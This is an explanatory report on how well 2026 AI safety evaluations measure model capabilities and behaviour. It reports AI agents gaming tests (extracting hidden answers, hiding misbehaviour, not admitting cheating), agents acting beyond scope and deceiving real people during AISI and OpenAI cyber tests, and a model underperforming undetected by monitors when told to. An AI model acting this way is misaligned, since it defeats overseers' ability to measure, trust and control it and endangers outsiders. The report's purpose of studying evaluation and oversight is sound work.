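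There is better evidence that models can recognise tests. In April 2026, AISI reported an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated test environment. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. A model has to recognise a test before it can behave differently in one, but neither finding shows that a model deliberately scored low.

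The best-documented result of such reasoning so far is cheating, which raises scores. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models that AISI checked tried to cheat on its hacking tests. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. This is weak evidence against widespread sandbagging, because a model that breaks the rules to succeed does not seem to be trying to fail. But a model could still behave differently when a high score has other consequences.

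METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, which suggested that the company would also notice something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. An ordinary test before release could not settle whether they had, and outside testers would need extensive access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

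### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

Cheating made METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol almost unusable. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted unfinished work containing code that would reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness.

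METR estimated the length of software task that Sol completes half the time, and the answer depended on how it scored those attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | No reliable value |

METR normally counts a task as failed if the model cheats on it. This makes the estimate too low if Sol could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes makes it too high unless Sol could have solved them all. METR cannot check how many Sol could have solved, but the two estimates show how much the result depends on that assumption, much like the bounds Manski recommends when data alone can't settle a question.

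Discarding the attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The interval then becomes so wide that its upper end is 11,400 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work.

METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. The result is close to meaningless as an estimate of Sol's horizon, but it is useful as a rough lower bound, since even the strictest scoring gives an interval that starts at 5 hours. A developer whose rule required stronger safeguards at a horizon of two hours could conclude that Sol had passed that threshold, unless METR had missed a lot of cheating.

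METR instead used OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend to judge whether Sol could fully automate AI research. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond existing models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. This inference is reasonable, but it relies partly on the trend, and Sol's own test might have shown a departure from that trend.

An honest model would also have been hard to measure, because METR has very few tasks longer than 16 hours and regards estimates above that length as unreliable. Suppose a set contains only five such tasks. A model that solves four of them has an 80% success rate on long tasks, but one more failure would reduce that to 60%. If it solves all five, the set has no task hard enough to show where it begins to fail. The shortage of long tasks mainly adds uncertainty at the upper end of the estimate, so a developer can conclude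 that a model's time horizon is at least 16 hours but not that it is below 100 hours.

Detecting cheating is unreliable. AISI uses a second model to search the records for it and treats the results as a minimum, because this monitor may miss cases. When asked, the tested models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

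A cheating attempt can also reveal a dangerous capability that the test was not designed to measure. If a model breaks into the testing system to find the answer, and testers record only that it failed the assigned task, they lose the evidence of its hacking ability.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Test conditions can also bias a result even when the test is run correctly. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features, and both scores accurately measure what the model did under the stated conditions.

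The lower score, 62.7% with the Standard harness, is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, but it underestimates Astra's best performance by at least 37 percentage points. More runs with the same harness would make the score more precise but would not reduce this bias. The higher score is better evidence for a deployment decision because paying users have access to OpenAI's features.

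### Errors in the answer key

Some tests mark correct answers as wrong. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. If each error had caused testers to reject the right answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%. The errors mattered little when the best models scored 5% on the hardest problems, because most of their failures had other causes. As models improve, faulty problems account for more of the remaining failures, and the scores understate the models' ability by more.

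Epoch's corrections largely removed this bias, but by September GPT-6 Astra had solved all 43 problems in the hardest part of the test. The corrected test can therefore show that a new model is very good at such problems, but not whether it is better than Astra.

SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test used in several forecasts described earlier, has errors that bias scores in opposite directions. OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed, and announced in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of these had checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the test. If the checks rejected every correct solution to those problems, a perfect programmer would score about 84%.

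OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which can raise their scores. A model that reproduces a published solution from its training data might even pass a check that rejects other correct solutions. Without knowing the size of each effect, nobody can tell whether a score is too high or too low. A difference of a few points between two leading models is then meaningless, although a rise from 10% to 80% would still be strong evidence of improvement.

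### How testers can make failures more informative

The simplest fix is to publish each score with the harness, token budget and number of attempts used, whether safeguards were on, and how the score changed as the budget rose. A single score is enough if more spending makes little difference, according to a note on metrics by METR (2026), but if the score is still rising, the measure has to account for spending.

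AISI now tests leading models with several computation budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test. It does this by checking whether more computation still lets a model solve harder tasks. This would help show whether a model failed because it is weak or because the test stopped too early.

Evaluations with large token budgets are expensive, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation that required five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run, or up to 27 billion tokens in total. Twenty runs that stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models, but it was hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve. Short runs can therefore show that a model is better than its predecessor, but they can't rule out that it could carry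 out a particular attack.

A developer can also build a safety margin into its test thresholds to allow for better tools and larger budgets. The right margin is hard to set because it can grow with each model. When AISI raised its budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the horizon rose about sixfold for one recent model, from 40 minutes to 4 hours, and sevenfold for the leading models. A developer that tested only with the smaller budget, and wanted to act before the true horizon reached 10 hours, would have to act when the leading models' measured horizon reached about 1.4 hours. If it assumed the earlier model's sixfold gain, it would wait until 1.7 hours, which would be too late. Testing with the larger budget is better where the developer can afford it.

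Harder tasks keep a test useful for longer, but sometimes only slightly. Transformer gives the example of Lab-Bench, a July 2024 test of biological skills. By that September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, close to the 79% scored by human experts with internet access.

Keeping tasks private reduces the risk that a model has seen the answers, but it also means fewer outsiders can look for mistakes. An organisation that keeps its tasks secret therefore needs to pay for the kind of audit that found the errors in FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. The American standards agency NIST began a testing programme with withheld data in July 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

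Reading the records of individual runs can reveal refusals, broken tools and cheating. AISI reviews these records by hand before it publishes capability results, and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its figures. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a tool to search its past test records for cheating. Such reviews take time, and testers may have little of it between a model's completion and its release.

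### Repetition by outside testers

Having a second team repeat a test can expose a weak harness or a mistaken scoring rule, as long as that team builds its own. If both teams use the same harness, they will repeat the same failure.

Outside testers depend on developers for access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026, press reports claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. AISI said that month that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October, a minister announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI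 models, minister says*).

Access can also come with conditions. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but acknowledged that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. It advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Realistic tests can be dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access during a cyber test because real attackers would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). By October it had tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and resumed most of its testing. These precautions are sensible, but an agent with less access than a real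 attacker would have may fail at tasks the attacker could complete, so testers need to report such restrictions along with the score.

Governments have started to agree on common methods. In July 2026, a network with members in Africa, Asia, Australia, Europe and North America completed its first guidance on good testing practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). On 12 October, AISI published guidance for developers, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which sets out the technical practices and controls it considers most urgent. AISI hopes to develop these with industry rather than impose them, and eventually to inform formal standards.

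According to the guidance, rapid progress has outpaced several existing practices, and risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building their models. A thorough capability test just before public release may therefore come too late, since the developer's staff may have used the model for months. But the guidance is voluntary, and a developer in a hurry to release a model has a reason not to follow it.

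### What would rule a capability out

Testers cannot realistically run enough trials of a dangerous task to rule out a one-in-a-million success. They can get a tighter bound by separately testing the steps that the task requires. Suppose every attack on a well-protected system requires a model to find an unknown flaw and then avoid detection. If the model fails all 300 trials of each step, the upper bound on its success rate is 1% for each. If success at one step is independent of success at the other, the bound for completing both is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. That is 100 successes per million attempts, compared with 10,000 for a 1% bound. Each 1% bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so testers can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

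The calculation fails if a model can reach the same outcome by another route. Models have already cheated on tests by finding routes the designers did not intend. A skilled user might also complete one of the two steps for the model, leaving only the 1% bound on the other.

This kind of reasoning is called an inability argument, and AISI published a template for one about cyberattacks in November 2024. It forms part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. To be convincing for a specific attack, it would need evidence on several points:

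1. The task is possible. A human expert, or a model with extra help, has completed it in the same test environment.
2. The testers tried hard enough. They had no less skill, money and time than the attackers in question, and the model's results stopped improving before it reached any limit they had set.
3. The model failed at easier tasks as well. It was unable to complete steps that every plausible form of the attack requires, and it failed by a wide margin.
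4. Nothing else explains the failures. The testers removed the safeguards, read the records for refusals and tool faults, and used further training to look for hidden ability.
5. The margin covers later improvements. It is larger than the likely gain from new tools and cheaper computation before the next test.
6. Another team got the same result with a harness of its own.

Testers could meet these conditions for a weak model that barely manages the simplest steps. They are much harder to meet for a model that completes most of an attack and fails near the end, because slightly better tools might let it succeed. In Irregular's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, no model succeeded against a fully protected target. A developer would need to know how many attempts the models made, what budget they had and how far they got before concluding that they were incapable of it.

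Even a successful argument applies only to a stated attacker, budget and period. Testers might conclude that a criminal group with $10,000 is unlikely to complete this attack with this model within six months. That conclusion would not cover a government with $10 million, and they would have to test again after six months. Six months would be too short a period if the developer planned to publish the model's weights, because it could not take them back.

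## Trials with people and behaviour outside the tests

Testers can run a capability test without mistakes, give the model a generous budget and still learn little about what will happen after release. A developer wants to know whether the model will help somebody do harm, or do harm itself, and can learn that from a score only if the test resembles the situation they are worried about. Trials in which people use a model for practical work come closer to that situation, as do records of what models have done outside the setting their testers intended.

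### What a score measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or behaviour that its users say it measures. A bathroom scale is a valid measure of weight but a very poor measure of fitness, however precise it is. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests reading a safety test as scientists read a paper, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. The Lab-Bench test mentioned earlier, on which o1-preview nearly matched human experts, measured answers to written questions. This supports a claim about the model's knowledge, but not a claim that a beginner with the model could do the work.

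Tests of behaviour have the same problem. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* recommended ways to test how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm. It starts from the premise that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". A common measure is the refusal rate. Suppose testers send each of two models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The first model refuses all 200, and the second refuses 95 of the harmful ones and 3 of the harmless ones. The first has the better refusal rate on harmful requests, but it is useless. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both kinds of error. Sometimes a refusal is itself harmful. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic counts it as a failure when a model declines to talk to a person in crisis.

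Single-question tests also miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Business Standard describes Anthropic's alternative, in which a second AI model plays the user and reacts to each answer. The tested model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point. A model with a 2% chance of a bad reply at each turn would fail 2% of single-question tests but 18% of ten-turn conversations (1 − 0.98^10). The real difference could be larger, since people who want harmful information tend to escalate gradually.

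Anthropic also wants developers to check AI graders against human experts. A grader's mistakes can distort the measured failure rate. Suppose 1% of a model's conversations are bad, and the grader catches all of them but also flags 3% of the good ones. The measured failure rate would be about 4%, and three-quarters of the flagged conversations would be fine. If a new model then has a measured rate of 3%, the developer can't tell whether the model behaves better or the grader made fewer mistakes.

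Even tests improved by these recommendations would have limits. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR in September that results become less accurate as evaluators move from a single model to a complete system and then to several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation. OpenAI's Dan Selsam wrote that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen, more hopeful on one point, thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to serve some long-term goal.

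A developer can check a behavioural test by comparing its results with behaviour in ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports such a comparison for models that often reason about what a test is meant to check. These models respected warnings more often in production than in tests, although one might expect the opposite. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for choosing between models, but it would have overstated how often they ignore warnings. Finding the direction of that error required production data.

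### Novices in a laboratory

Misuse risk depends on what a person can do with the model that they could not do without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call this harmful capability uplift and argue that it should be a core measure of AI safety. It is close to the marginal risk discussed earlier, but researchers measure it in people, by giving one group a model and another group only conventional tools and comparing the results.

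From June to August 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest such trial in a biology laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading AI models, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, everyone attempted tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus, and assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

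Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so Hong and colleagues found no significant difference.

This result does not show that AI had no effect, because the interval includes both a three-quarters cut in the success rate and a 2.6-fold increase. The trial was too small to distinguish between these possibilities because so few people succeeded in either group. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. An 80% chance would require about 630 people.

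Suppose a developer starts out thinking it equally likely that AI doubles a novice's odds and that it has no effect. If it learns only that the difference was not significant, it should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%, because 64% of such trials would miss a doubling and about 95% would find no significant difference if AI had no effect. The actual counts of four and five are somewhat stronger evidence and lower the probability to about 30%. If the developer's decision threshold is below 30%, the trial should not change its decision.

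Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than a planned one. The AI group also had the higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and did better at keeping cells alive, the core task at which most people succeeded (68.8% against 55.3%). AI probably gave a modest benefit, and a very large one is unlikely for these people, models and tasks.

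Before the trial, experts and superforecasters badly underestimated how hard the work would be. They predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the sequence. That would have been about 21 people with AI, but only 4 completed it. Their view that AI would roughly double the rate could still be right, because the ratio they predicted, 2.25, is inside the trial's interval.

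### Why an old trial cannot clear a new model

The trial used the models of mid-2025, and a developer deciding about a model in late 2026 would need to know why AI had helped so little. One reason was that the models made mistakes, which were frequent on the task that depended most on detailed analysis. Newer models may make far fewer. Another reason was that the work required practical skill, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A better model might do little to teach that skill unless it can watch people work and correct them.

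The participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. But the people who used AI most were no more successful than the others at the one task where Hong and colleagues could check, so more use alone doesn't seem to improve results. People's skill with AI and the tools built around it will also change.

The trial cannot separate these causes, so nobody can calculate what its result would be with a 2026 model. Hong and colleagues say that their findings may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. Their participants were beginners working alone, whereas a developer also has to consider trained people and groups. But the trial also removed obstacles that a real novice would face, by providing a laboratory and materials and by not requiring participants to combine the tasks into one project.

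### Programmers who felt faster

The laboratory forecasters may have been right about the direction of the effect, but informed people in another trial got it wrong. In the METR study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, which took about two hours each on average. The researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI for each task.

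| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Programmers, before the work | 24% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Economists | 39% shorter |
| Programmers, after the work | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to take 76 minutes with it. They took 119, and afterwards believed they had taken about 80.

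These forecasters would have felt safe claiming only the direction of the effect, which is the fourth rung on the ladder of precision described earlier. They had reason to, because earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster. But those experiments used artificial tasks, in one case writing a simple web server, while Becker and colleagues studied programmers working on large, mature projects that had strict standards and that they already knew very well. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. Many of the causes were specific to this kind of work, so the result does not show that AI slows programmers down in general. Becker and colleagues also warned that later models might speed up even these programmers.

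The mistaken impression afterwards may matter more for deployment decisions than the slowdown, because developers often ask users whether a model helped them. Here, experienced users with a direct view of their own work thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Impressions do not always err towards optimism. In the biology trial, people with AI became less convinced over the weeks that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

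*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes a later and much larger dataset, with records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. This makes it plausible that AI moves work from writing code to checking it. It does not confirm or overturn the METR result, because nobody assigned AI to these teams at random or timed them on a fixed set of jobs.

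In both trials, forecasters overestimated how well people would do with AI, whereas forecasters in the surveys and tournaments described earlier mostly underestimated AI's test scores. Two trials are not many, but we would expect this pattern if scores rise faster than people's ability to use the models. A forecaster who raises their estimates to correct for past underestimates of scores could therefore make forecasts of practical help less accurate.

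### Assumptions that failed during tests

Trials like these cannot show what a model will do on its own initiative. Some of the best evidence about that came from accidents in 2026, when agents being tested acted against people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test.

The UK institute's case is the best documented. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the intended scope, some of which involved deceiving real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Investigators found no resulting harm, though in several cases this depended on an alert person. The agents used the internet access that the test allowed and, as Scientific American also notes, did not break out of their test environment. The developers' cyber filters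 were off.

The agents were trying to complete the exercise, and the institute's account identifies several assumptions behind the test that turned out to be wrong:

- Agents would use the internet to download tools. AISI did not expect them to direct actions at real people. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.
- Safety training made some instructions unnecessary. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving outsiders.
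- The agents could solve the task as intended. In some runs, faulty instructions led an agent to believe that it had to go beyond the task's scope. This is only part of the explanation, because agents sometimes did so with correct instructions too.
- Each run was separate. One agent left accounts and messages online that later agents found and used.

The last of these also affects the statistics. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), but this rate is not a reliable guide to how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and the runs influenced one another, so the usual error margins do not apply. AISI also cannot yet say how far the agents understood that they were affecting the real world. The incident is strong evidence that such behaviour is possible, but very weak evidence of how often it would occur in a public product with its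 filters on.

Developers' own tests failed in similar ways. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Within a few months, three testing organisations had been wrong about the boundaries of their own tests, so an isolated blunder is an unlikely explanation.

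None of these exercises was designed to measure whether an agent would leave outsiders alone. An agent that solved the challenge would have received the same score either way, and AISI learned of the behaviour from a security alarm. A developer with accurate cyber scores for all seven models could still have known nothing about the risk that caused the incident. Testers can now add this behaviour to their tests, but the tests still won't cover behaviours they haven't anticipated.

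Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access, according to Ryan. This makes accidents less likely, but it also removes the conditions under which the behaviour appeared. Monitoring models in ordinary use can provide some of the missing evidence, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending its monitoring to most of the company's internal use of agents. For training, Anthropic modified its monitor to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

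### How late the evidence arrives

Trials and incident records have nearly opposite strengths.

| | Randomised trial | Incident record |
|---|---|---|
| Best at showing | Whether a model changed what people achieved, and roughly by how much | That a behaviour is possible, and which precaution failed |
| Delay in the 2025–26 cases | About eight months from the biology trial's start to publication | From a few days to more than three months before disclosure |
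| Main gaps | Rare outcomes, skilled groups and later models | Frequency, and anything that nobody noticed or reported |

A trial with 77 people in each group has almost no chance of revealing something that only one user in 10,000 will manage to do. A popular model has enough users for such a case to occur, but the harm may happen before anyone has evidence of the risk. Incident records also lack a comparison group. If a criminal who used a model carries out an attack, investigators may not be able to tell whether the attack would have succeeded without the model.

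Neither kind of evidence fits the usual release schedule. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. The biology trial needed eight weeks in the laboratory alone. Two new models came out during those weeks, and the researchers gave them to participants partway through.

How much the delay matters depends on the result. If a trial had found that a model greatly helped novices, the finding would still be useful a year later, because the developer would have good reason to expect a stronger successor to help at least as much until a new trial showed otherwise. The July incidents likewise remain a reason to restrict what later agents can reach during tests. A finding of little or no help becomes outdated much sooner, since the next model may remove whatever held people back.

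Researchers could shorten the delay by repeating a smaller trial with each generation of models and counting intermediate steps as well as completed work. In the biology trial, the intermediate steps showed a consistent pattern, while the nine completions were too few to show one. Repeated trials would also show whether practical help rises with test scores, which a single trial cannot do. The results would still come several weeks after the newest model, so a developer would have to decide on the first release without them.

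## Deployment decisions made without a firm answer

Since 2025, developers that could neither confirm nor rule out a dangerous capability have often treated the model as if it had the capability. They apply the safeguards their own rules require at that capability level, then release the model. This is usually called precautionary classification. The labels are easy to misread, because a model that its developer treats as "High" in biology may be unable to do what the High level describes.

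### Precaution with safeguards already prepared

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established whether the model crossed the company's threshold for helping people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, quote Anthropic's finding of "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway". Anthropic could no longer show that the model was safely below the threshold, as it had for earlier models, so it applied protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These guard against theft of the model's weights and against universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that reliably get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request.

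OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT Agent, which can use a web browser and other tools on its own. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent gave such help, but applied the High safeguards anyway. It had described its preparations for High models in June.

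In February 2026, OpenAI did the same for cyberattacks with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. High here means a model can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI had been planning since December as though each new model might reach this level. Those plans included training models to respond safely to harmful requests and setting up an advisory group of security professionals (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*).

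In all three cases, the company had time to prepare safeguards before the first model that needed them. Google gets a similar head start by using a lower threshold as an early warning. Newman and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed this threshold for cyberattacks in spring 2025. A false alarm at that stage wastes some preparation, which is a smaller loss than restricting a finished model.

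After a precautionary classification, the safeguards are already in place, so the developer has less reason to find out whether the model needs them, and users may put up with unnecessary refusals for years.

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI was less prepared for Astra. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. The 2025 framework describes safeguards for High models, but for Critical ones it requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

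OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company concluded on 6 August, from a few days of internal tests and from expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It announced this the next day. It paused internal work with its model Astra that did not meet new security controls and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

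OpenAI continued smaller-scale development under stricter controls instead of halting all development. On 1 September, it announced both that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI therefore never officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards, so the rule requiring a halt never clearly applied. If "cannot rule out" had counted as reaching the threshold, the rule would have applied from early August until OpenAI specified the new safeguards.

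The evidence for the final rating was much stronger than for the earlier precautionary ones because Astra had succeeded at difficult attacks in testing. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

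These results still left room for judgement, because a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. OpenAI chose the stricter reading, although that meant stronger safeguards and a more limited release. At first, only a small group of testers would get Astra's advanced cyber capabilities, and defenders would get wider access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix their own systems.

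OpenAI also had to judge whether the safeguards worked. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915^10). OpenAI has other protections, including filters and closer monitoring of risky accounts, so the refusal rate alone doesn't show how much harm the safeguards prevent.

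One of these layers is a monitor that checks the model's internal activity at every token during training and testing, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

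OpenAI disclosed at launch that when its testers told Astra to underperform deliberately in evaluations, the model could do so without the monitors detecting it. This could not make the Critical cyber rating too high, since a model cannot fake a working attack by holding back, but it weakens any conclusion that Astra lacks some other dangerous capability. OpenAI had seen these failures mainly when it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra does this on its own initiative.

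OpenAI had also failed to take precautions when it should have. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in July, because it had underestimated what the model could do. "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," said Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. A company that waits for a suspicious test score before taking precautions will miss cases like this, where nobody suspects the model is so capable.

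### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its behaviour more than its capability. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also quotes her describing a trade-off. Users want a model that keeps working when it meets an obstacle, which GPT-6.1 did better than earlier models, but the obstacle may be a restriction that the model should follow.

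OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities could not settle this decision. The company was already selling a model rated Critical, so the new model's cyber rating could not explain why one was acceptable and the other was not. Jain described an "extremely high bar" for safety and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend), but did not give a failure rate that the model had exceeded.

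Withholding a model has usually meant a delay. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic initially kept its Mythos model from the public because it was too good at finding software flaws, and released a version several months later. GPT-6.1's successor likewise came out within two months.

### When Anthropic's tests stopped giving clear answers

In February 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that the model was below its next thresholds for automating AI research and for helping to make weapons, but acknowledged that these capabilities were becoming harder to rule out with confidence. The model had reached the top of most of the automated research tests, so a high score no longer distinguished a useful assistant from a system that could replace a researcher. Anthropic relied more on the opinions of its staff, some of whom used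 the model every day.

The checks for deliberate underperformance were also limited. According to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic drew 1,000 records at random from its dangerous-capability tests and had another of its models look for signs of deliberate underperformance. Researchers then read the suspicious records and found no explicit case. By the 3/n rule described earlier, this puts the rate below about 0.3%, but only for underperformance that the second model would notice. Anthropic warned that such a check could easily miss subtle cases.

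Thezvi thought Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 protections, but he also thought its process was "breaking down" and could not be relied on for Opus 5. To detect a model that holds back during testing, he suggested comparing its dangerous skills with related harmless ones. If a model is excellent at ordinary laboratory biology but poor at the parts useful for weapons, testers should ask why. This comparison would not catch a model that held back on both.

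Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) distinguishes CB-1, the ability to help make known chemical or biological weapons, from CB-2, which concerns new ones. In September, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It argued that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic believed ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. These weaknesses limited how far the model could replace scarce human experts. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same biological safeguards as its Fable models.

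This resembles the inability arguments described earlier, and it fails if somebody can work around the weakness, for example by having an expert do that part.

The comparison with the previous model is less convincing by itself. If each model is 10% better than the last, every step looks modest, but eight steps make the model more than twice as good (1.1^8 ≈ 2.1). Anthropic therefore needs to keep comparing new models with the threshold as well as with their predecessors.

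Anthropic found no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop new offensive cyber capabilities. It still chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce false alarms. A wider margin is useful when a developer is uncertain, because the developer can narrow it later without retraining or withdrawing the model.

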